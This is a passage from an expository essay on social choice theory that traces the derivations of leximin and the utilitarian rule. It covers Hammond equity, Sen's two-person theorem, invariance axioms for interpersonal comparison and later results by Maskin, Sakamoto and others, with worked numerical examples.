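By 1975 several people were circulating results of this kind. In August of that year d'Aspremont and Gevers presented a paper at a congress in Toronto, and Sen gave his as a lecture in London, Ontario. Both papers cite manuscripts by Hammond and by Steven Strasnick, a doctoral student in philosophy at Harvard. Arrow writes in a 1978 article, later published in Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (2014), that Strasnick and Hammond worked independently. D'Aspremont and Gevers add that Hammond acknowledged a debt to Strasnick for the argument behind the proof.

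Strasnick's basic notion was "priority", a comparison of how strongly two people's conflicting preferences should count in a social choice. He also extended the Pareto principle from individuals to groups. If a population is divided into groups and the rule ranks x above y for each group taken alone, it must also rank x above y for the whole population.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff published a refutation of Strasnick's proof in December 1976. Wolff (2016) explains in *A Letter from John Rawls* that he objected to Strasnick's use of Arrow's framework, which uses only rankings, for a theory that implicitly needs measurable amounts of utility. Wolff thought Strasnick's premises, correctly interpreted, were tautologies. He sent a copy of the refutation to Rawls, who replied in March 1977 that he had not yet had time to read it. Rawls believed the theorems were correct but badly presented.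 He knew of four or five proofs of the difference principle, "all more or less the same", and added that "it's hard to know what their real significance is".

Wolff's objection to Strasnick does not affect Hammond's theorem, because each step in the chain depends only on who is better off than whom. Rawls's doubt about significance is harder to answer, and Sen's paper is the most careful early attempt to do so.

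### Sen's two-person theorem

Sen's paper gave leximin its name, "for brevity, and not out of disrespect". He intended his axioms to separate the parts of the Rawlsian approach so that readers could judge each one, not to justify the rule. He began with a two-person society.

Two of Sen's four conditions are unrestricted domain and independence. The third, which he took from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, is the "grading principle". It compares the two positions in option x with the two in option y, regardless of who occupies them. If the positions can be paired so that x is at least as high as y in both pairs, x is at least as good as y, and if x is also higher in one pair, x is better. The fourth condition is two-person equity, which is Hammond's axiom restricted to a society of two people. Sen proves that, with at least three options, leximin is the only rule that satisfies all four.

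The short proof has only one difficult case, where x has the higher minimum and y the higher maximum, such as x = (3, 5) and y = (1, 9). The proof uses a third alternative, z = (2, 2.5). Two-person equity makes z at least as good as y, because the worse-off person prefers z. The grading principle makes x better than z, because both positions are higher in x. So x is better than y, and by independence this does not depend on whether z is available.

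Sen thought the case for leximin was strongest here. If nobody can say how much either person gains or loses, it seems reasonable to let the worse-off of the two decide.

### From two people to a billion

To extend the two-person rule to larger societies, Sen adds a stronger anonymity condition and an axiom he calls "binary build-up". The axiom applies when each person has the same rank under x as under y. If the two-person rule ranks x above y for every pair in a set of pairs that together include everyone, then x must rank above y for the whole society.

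In the earlier example, x = (2, 3, 3) and y = (1, 10, 10). If we pair the first person with each of the others, both pairs must choose between (2, 3) and (1, 10). Leximin selects (2, 3) each time, so x wins. But the first person belongs to both pairs, and so counts twice. In a society of a billion, that person could belong to 999,999,999 pairs while everyone else belonged to one.

The utilitarian rule violates binary build-up for this reason. If the first person gains 5 and the other two lose 3 each, the gain exceeds the loss within each pair but not the combined loss of 6. Sen thought it more reasonable to require that nobody belong to more than one pair. The utilitarian rule satisfies that version, and Strasnick's condition about groups includes it.

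Hammond derived leximin without mentioning binary build-up. Sen replies that leximin satisfies binary build-up anyway, so anyone who accepts leximin has accepted it. He then shows how its effect enters through conditions that look much milder. One of them, which he takes from the 1975 version of d'Aspremont and Gevers's paper, is the "elimination of indifferent individuals", a form of separability that lets one rank two options as if the people indifferent between them did not exist. Together with two-person equity, this condition implies Hammond's equity axiom.

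Sen proves that these two conditions, with unrestricted domain and independence, lead to concern with a single person. Suppose x = (2, 5, 15) and y = (1, 10, 20), so that only the first person prefers x. Now let z = (1.5, 10, 15). The third person is indifferent between x and z and can be ignored, so by two-person equity x is at least as good as z. The second person is indifferent between z and y, so in the same way z is at least as good as y. Therefore x is at least as good as y, even though two of the three people prefer y. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of opponents, one at a time. The argument is Hammond's chain without its final step, and it requires neither Pareto nor anonymity.

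Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, later proved a more general result about methods that compare welfare levels, have an unrestricted domain and satisfy independence. If the choices made by such a method are equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, they are equitable in the same sense in every case. "Equitable" can mean following leximin, so a society that uses such a method and follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent must follow it in every case.

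Before Hammond's result made the two-person judgement look decisive, Sen had already given a reason to hesitate about extending it to larger societies. He called the transition from two people to many "a long one", and asked whether one person's preference should prevail in a community of a billion even if it goes against everyone else's interests. Accepting two-person equity in a society of two does not by itself commit anyone to accepting it when a billion others are present, even if those others are indifferent, so the derivation also needs the separability condition.

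Sen also thought the force of the objection depends on what one can measure. If gains and losses are comparable, it is hard to defend ranking (2.001, 4) at least as high as (2, 10), where the loss is 6,000 times the gain. If only levels are comparable, the sizes of the gain and loss have no meaning, and the objection no longer applies. One can still count people, however, and Sen still described the single-person version as "very extreme" for large populations. He did not regard this as a defence of utilitarianism, which can violate two-person equity even where he found that axiom appealing. Hammond later moved toward utilitarianism. He told Mongin that he agreed with Harsanyi about maximizing expected utility in the original position, although he preferred a different concept of utility.

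### Aggregation and non-aggregation

One can reject leximin for ignoring numbers and still think that numbers should not always decide. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought that it should do so however many people are watching. On this view, one person's large gain outweighs any number of small losses, which is a much weaker requirement than leximin.

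The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden asked in 2010 whether a ranking could respect both this judgement and Sen's objection. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (Sakamoto 2023, revised January 2025) sets out their result. An aggregation principle lets large enough gains for everyone else outweigh one person's small loss, while a non-aggregation principle lets a large enough gain for the poorest person outweigh small losses for any number of rich people. Both principles are weak, but no ranking satisfies them together with weak Pareto, the Pigou–Dalton principle and replication invariance. Replication invariance means that replacing every person with the same number of copies doesn't change how two distributions rank.

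A numerical example shows the conflict. Suppose one person is at 10 and nine are at 100, and a change to 9 and 105 is acceptable under aggregation. By replication invariance, the same change is acceptable for a hundred copies of this society, with 100 poor people and 900 rich. Suppose also that under non-aggregation it is acceptable to take 1 from every rich person to give one of the poorest people 2. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, it is then acceptable to share this gain equally among all the poor, which gives each of them 0.02. After six rounds of this, the poor are at 9.12 and the rich at 99. Every step was acceptable, but together they leave everyone worse off than at the start, which violates weak Pareto.

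Fleurbaey and Tungodden's way out was to give up replication invariance. They proposed the "geometric Gini" ordering, which, like the weighted sum that Endriss uses to approximate leximin, gives each rank a fixed fraction of the weight of the rank below. Sakamoto objects that this only postpones the problem, because in a large population the higher ranks have almost no weight. Suppose each rank's weight is that of the rank below divided by 1.01. Then a million people at 100 rank above a society with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 people at 300. The loss of 10 at the bottom has full weight, while the gains of 200 for 999,000 people add up to less than 1 after weighting. (Sakamoto applies the weights to square roots of well-being, which gives the same verdict.)

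Sakamoto also derives leximin from a stronger non-aggregation principle, without assuming Hammond equity. The principle requires that, for any gain to one person, however small, there is some smaller loss that one may impose on any number of better-off people to provide that gain, as long as they remain better off. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this principle together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, even though the principle seems far more moderate than Hammond equity, which allows a tiny gain to justify a huge loss.

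To see why, compare (2, 3) with (1, 10), and suppose that a gain of 0.5 for one person justifies a loss of 0.1 for each better-off person. Make 75 copies of (1, 10). Raise one of the poor from 1 to 1.5 and take 0.1 from all 75 rich people, then do the same for each of the other poor people. The poor end up at 1.5 and the rich at 2.5. Replication invariance then implies that (1.5, 2.5) is at least as good as (1, 10), and strong Pareto implies that (2, 3) is better than both. If the permissible loss were smaller than 0.1, the argument would need more copies.

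Replication invariance contributes less to the argument than it appears to. Even without it, the principle justifies a change in which 75 people gain 0.5 each and 75 others lose 7.5 each. Each sacrifice is small, but the same people make it again for every person below them, with no limit on the total. In Hammond's chain, one person's small gains justify large losses for one opponent after another, whereas in Sakamoto's, many people's gains justify small losses that accumulate for the same opponents. Both arguments proceed step by step, without a direct assessment of the complete change.

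Sakamoto's own proposal limits the priority to people below a poverty threshold. It ranks distributions by a weighted combination of the total shortfall below the threshold and average well-being, with weights that depend on the size of the population. A large gain for someone below the threshold can outweigh small losses for everyone above it, while one person's small loss cannot block large gains for a big enough share of the population. Sakamoto proves that no fixed number of people, such as a thousand, could replace this share. If large gains for a fixed number of people always outweighed one person's small loss, the ranking would violate either weak Pareto or the non-aggregation principle.

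## What can be compared between people: the theorems of 1977 and 1978

Hammond obtained leximin by assuming an axiom that already favours the worse-off person in conflicts between two people. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers derived that axiom from the assumption that an observer can tell who is better off than whom but not by how much. They derived the utilitarian rule from a different assumption about measurement. Their paper therefore raised the possibility that Rawls's followers and the utilitarians disagree mainly about which comparisons between people make sense.

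### Invariance axioms

Utility numbers, like temperatures, depend partly on the choice of scale. An invariance axiom specifies which changes of scale count only as changes of notation and requires the social ranking to stay the same under all of them. If the axiom includes more changes, the ranking can use less of the information in the numbers.

Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility from 0 to 4 and lowers Bob's from 25 to 16. The table shows three invariance axioms and what one permitted change of scale does to these numbers.

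| What is comparable | Permitted replacement for each utility uᵢ | Example | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | φ(uᵢ), with the same strictly increasing function φ for everybody | Take square roots | 0 to 2 | 5 to 4 |
| Gains only | aᵢ + b·uᵢ, with a separate aᵢ for each person and one positive b | Add 100 to Ann's numbers | 100 to 104 | 25 to 16 |
| Levels and gains | a + b·uᵢ, with the same a and the same positive b for everybody | Double everything and add 10 | 10 to 18 | 60 to 42 |

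In the original numbers, Ann is worse off than Bob throughout, and Bob's loss is more than twice Ann's gain. After taking square roots, Ann is still worse off, but her gain is now twice Bob's loss, so the sizes of gains and losses can't be compared under the first axiom. Adding 100 to Ann's numbers keeps her gain at 4 and Bob's loss at 9 but makes her better off than Bob, so levels can't be compared under the second axiom. The third axiom preserves both kinds of comparison, but the zero point is still arbitrary, which turns out to matter a good deal.

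D'Aspremont and Gevers also considered giving everybody a common zero but a separate unit. This is equivalent to allowing no comparisons between people. It allows us to add 1 to everybody's numbers and then double only Ann's, which moves her old zero to 2 and Bob's to 1, so their zeros are not comparable.

### Comparable gains and the utilitarian rule

By their first theorem, a social welfare functional must be the utilitarian rule if it covers every list of utility functions, satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and treats only gains as comparable between people.

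The vectors (1, 4, 10) and (3, 5, 7), which both sum to 15, illustrate the proof. Subtracting the smaller of each person's two numbers from both leaves (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 0). The axiom permits this because each person's zero is arbitrary. Anonymity allows the results to be sorted into (0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 2). Subtracting again gives (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). These are the same list in a different order, so they tie, and the original vectors must tie too. If one vector has the higher sum, somebody's utility in it can be lowered until the sums match. The lowered vector then ties with the other one, and the original is better than both by strong Pareto.

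The mathematician John Milnor had used this argument for individual decisions under uncertainty, with possible circumstances in place of people. The argument gives no independent reason to think that levels are morally unimportant. If each person's zero of utility can be moved independently, nobody can say that Ann is worse off than Bob, and d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the invariance axiom itself produces the utilitarian lack of concern for levels.

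### Comparable levels and leximin

When only levels are comparable, the size of a gain or loss cannot affect the verdict. Hammond equity covers, for example, the choice between (2, 3) and (1, 10). An increasing function that leaves 1 and 10 unchanged and sends 2 to 8 and 3 to 9 turns this into a choice between (8, 9) and (1, 10). The worse-off person's gain from the first option rises from 1 to 7, and the other person's loss falls from 7 to 1. The invariance axiom still requires the same verdict in both cases. A suitable increasing function can turn any conflict of this shape into any other, so all of them must receive the same verdict.

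The same function would also change the utilities of any bystanders, so the proof requires separability, which allows one to return these indifferent people to their old levels without affecting the ranking. Anonymity then extends the result to every other pair of people.

The verdict cannot be a tie. If (2, 3) tied with (1, 10), then (1.5, 3) would also tie with (1, 10), because the four levels are in the same order in both conflicts. So (2, 3) would tie with (1.5, 3). This would violate strong Pareto, since one person is better off in (2, 3) and nobody is worse off.

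So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does, a result that d'Aspremont (1985) calls the equity-inequity lemma in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*. If the worse-off person wins, the strict version of Hammond equity holds, and Hammond's chain of steps leads to leximin. If the better-off person wins, the same chain in reverse leads to leximax, which compares the best-off people first, then the second best-off, and so on down, and therefore ranks (0, 10) above (9, 9). To exclude leximax, d'Aspremont and Gevers add an axiom they thought needed no comment, "minimal equity", which requires only that the rule not be leximax.

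D'Aspremont's version of minimal equity requires only one conflict in which the option the worse-off person prefers is at least as good as the other. Almost anyone would accept that (8, 9) is at least as good as (1, 10). But anyone who accepts this, along with the other conditions, must also rank (2.001, 4) above (2, 10). Hammond had to assume that the worse-off person's preference prevails in both cases. With minimal equity, the easy case is enough, because the two cases are equivalent under the invariance axiom.

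Separability is also an important condition. D'Aspremont reports a result by Gevers and Kevin Roberts about rules that treat only levels as comparable and satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity, but not necessarily separability. Under any such rule, one rank always decides when the two options differ at that rank. It need not be the lowest or highest. A rule for three people could compare the middle person first, then the lowest and then the highest. If a bystander at 0 is added to the choice between (2, 3) and (1, 10), the middle levels are 2 and 1, so the first option wins. If the bystander is at 20, the middle levels are 3 and 10, so the second option wins. Separability rules out such a rule because it doesn't let the ranking depend on the level of someone who is equally well off under both options.

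### When levels and gains are both comparable

D'Aspremont and Gevers found neither of their two starting points very natural. They thought that leximin's apparent advantage of needing less information is illusory once any comparison between people is allowed. In their view, the natural assumption was that levels and gains are both comparable. They ended by asking which rules, apart from leximin and the utilitarian rule, would then satisfy the remaining conditions.

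In *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, Deschamps and Gevers (1978) proved that, when there are at least three people, only leximin and "weakly utilitarian" rankings of utility vectors can satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity and the invariance axiom for full comparability together. A weakly utilitarian ranking places one vector above another whenever its sum of utilities is larger.

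The theorem doesn't specify how a weakly utilitarian rule breaks ties between equal sums. It could use leximin, which ranks (2, 7, 7) above (2, 5, 9). Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, points out that it could equally use leximax. The theorem needs the restriction to three or more people because, with two, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, and a rule that gives the lower utility twice the weight of the higher one satisfies every condition.

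With three or more people, there is nothing between the two extremes. This is surprising, because there are obvious candidates.

Prioritarian rules add up a function of utility that rises more slowly at higher levels, so that gains to the worse-off count for more. If the function is the square root, (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4 and (0, 9) scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the equal division wins. But if every level rises by 100, (104, 104) scores about 20.40 and (100, 109) scores about 20.44, so the unequal division wins. Under full comparability, adding 100 to every level is only a change of notation, so it should not reverse the ranking.

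**Weighting ranks.** One could instead give the lowest of three people a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. Adding 100 to everybody's level now adds 600 to every score, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose two people would be at (5, 5.4) under one option and (4, 7) under another, while a third is equally well off under both. If the third person is at 0, the other two hold the upper ranks, with weights 2 and 1, so the scores are 15.4 and 15 and the first option wins. If the third person is at 10, the other two hold the lower ranks, with weights 3 and 2, so the scores are 35.8 and 36 and the second option wins. The ranking therefore depends on the level of someone the choice doesn't affect, which violates separability.

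Choosing the weights more carefully does not help. Suppose that one unit for the worse-off of two people is always worth r units for the better-off, as long as their order does not change. Separability requires r to be the same whoever else is present. Now take Ann, Bob and Carol, from lowest to highest. One unit for Ann is worth r units for Bob, and each of those is worth r units for Carol, so one unit for Ann is worth r² units for Carol. But Ann is also worse off than Carol, so one unit for Ann must be worth r units for Carol. Since r is positive and equal to r², it must be 1, which gives the utilitarian rule. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fail because r is 2 between neighbours but 4 between the bottom and the top. Leximin avoids this result because no finite gain for the better-off person makes up for a loss to the worse-off one. Leximax avoids it because no finite gain for the worse-off person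 makes up for a loss to the better-off one. Sakamoto's elementary proof of the theorem has a similar structure. It uses a threshold for acceptable transfers, which separability forces to be the same at every rank. The only possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to leximin, weak utilitarianism and leximax.

Someone can adopt any of these compromises by giving up the condition it violates. The square-root rule can be used if zero has a real meaning, such as a poverty line, and only the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 100 multiplies each score by 10, so (4, 4) still ranks above (0, 9). Sen had suggested that there might be a level of utility below which misery dominates, and zero cannot be arbitrary in a rule that uses such a level.

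Rank weights are still possible if separability is weakened. Sakamoto replaces it with "rank separability", under which a person whose level is unchanged can be ignored only if their rank is unchanged too. He argues that someone who cares about relative inequality may well want the levels of unaffected people to matter. If one person could have either 10 or 8, that person is the worst-off when two unaffected people are at 90 and 100, but not when they are at 1 and 0. Together with strong Pareto, full comparability and the Pigou–Dalton principle, the weaker condition allows a family of rules he calls "generalized leximin". These rules divide the ranks into blocks from the bottom up and compare weighted sums for the lowest block first, moving to the next block only if there is a tie. The rule is leximin if every block contains a single rank, and if one block contains everybody, it follows a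 rank-weighted sum whenever those sums differ.

### Continuity selects the utilitarian rule

Maskin (1978), in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, chose between the two remaining rules in a different way. He called the assumption that gains are comparable but levels are not "somewhat arbitrary", and assumed full comparability instead. He proved that a social welfare functional which also satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity must be the utilitarian rule. He did not need minimal equity to exclude leximax, because leximax, like leximin, violates continuity.

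By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, continuity and separability imply that the ranking orders alternatives by the sum of some function of each person's utility. Anonymity implies that this function, g, is the same for everyone. It remains to show that the graph of g is a straight line. The following argument is Maskin's, slightly rearranged.

Set g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and suppose that g(0.4) = 1/2, so that (0.4, 0.4) ties with (0, 1). Since changes of origin and unit don't affect the ranking, g must reach its halfway value four-tenths of the way up between any two levels. Between 0 and 0.4 this happens at 0.16, so g(0.16) = 1/4. Between 0.4 and 1 it happens at 0.64, so g(0.64) = 3/4. The value halfway between 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, so g must equal 1/2 four-tenths of the way from 0.16 to 0.64, which is 0.352. This contradicts the assumption that g reaches 1/2 at 0.4. The contradiction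 disappears only if the halfway point is 0.5, and applying this to smaller and smaller intervals makes g a straight line.

Maskin also compared leximin and the utilitarian rule under full comparability, where both use the same information. They differ on only two of the six conditions he lists. Leximin satisfies Hammond equity but not continuity, and the reverse is true of the utilitarian rule.

### Do the two rules differ only in information?

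D'Aspremont and Gevers concluded in 1977 that the two rules differ only in their informational basis. D'Aspremont later called this a "disturbing conclusion", since it seems to turn a moral dispute into one about measurement.

The conclusion holds for the sets of axioms they compared, but it does not explain why anyone should hold either view. Hammond's theorem already implied that someone who can measure gains perfectly can still follow leximin. When levels and gains are both comparable, both rules remain possible, and choosing between them requires deciding whether the worse-off person should take priority even when their gain is tiny and the other person's loss is huge.

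The reason for accepting an invariance axiom also matters. A utilitarian has nothing to add up if nobody can measure gains, but requiring the ranking to ignore measurable gains is a moral judgement stated as a technical condition. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves allow in their 2002 survey that judgements about equity can be a reason for discarding information. Sakamoto endorses a related objection by Michael Morreau and John Weymark, who argue that these axioms require only that the ranking not change with the scale, which drastically restricts the possible rules, and that they do not express comparability at all. For example, the axiom excludes the square-root rule only because the axiom treats zero as arbitrary, even though the rule's supporters can compare both levels and gains.

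The 2002 survey contains a result that makes the informational reading look weaker still. Suppose an observer can say which of two gains is larger, for any people and any options, but not how many times larger. One might expect this to be enough for utilitarianism. It is not. Compare (4, 4, 4) with (1, 2, 8.5), and then with (1, 2, 9.5). Changing 8.5 to 9.5 does not alter the order of any of the levels or of any of the differences between them. Yet the utilitarian rule ranks the equal vector higher in the first case, by 12 to 11.5, and lower in the second, by 12 to 12.5. With strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, the only rule left for three or more people is again leximin. So leximin can follow even when the observer knows that a loss is larger than a gain. (The result depends on gaps in the range of utilities. If the levels fill a whole interval, the order of all the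 differences also fixes their ratios.)

These theorems all take comparisons between people as given, without explaining where they come from. Hammond himself, writing with Fleurbaey in 2004, considered this a serious defect of the whole approach. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply a basis for comparing gains. They call utilities comparable if some common unit, such as an amount of a good, raises everyone's utility by the same number wherever they start. For example, if each person's utility is an amount of money plus some function of the other things they consume, a dollar can serve as the unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that the 1977 characterization of the utilitarian rule still holds when restricted to utilities that are comparable in this sense.

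This answers part of Maskin's complaint, because it describes a situation in which gains can be compared but levels cannot. The comparison is still not morally neutral, since using a dollar as the unit counts an extra dollar as the same gain for a rich person and a poor one, which many people would reject. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their numbers measure what people feel. They also show that the same preferences may allow several units, and that different units generally lead to different utilitarian rankings, so choosing between them requires further economic or moral reasons. A common unit exists only if, from every starting point, some change would benefit everybody. There is no such change when self-interested people divide a fixed income, the problem Sen used to compare Rawls with Bentham. Even when a unit exists, it fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant,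 so it cannot be used to identify the worst-off person, and leximin still needs a separate way to compare levels.
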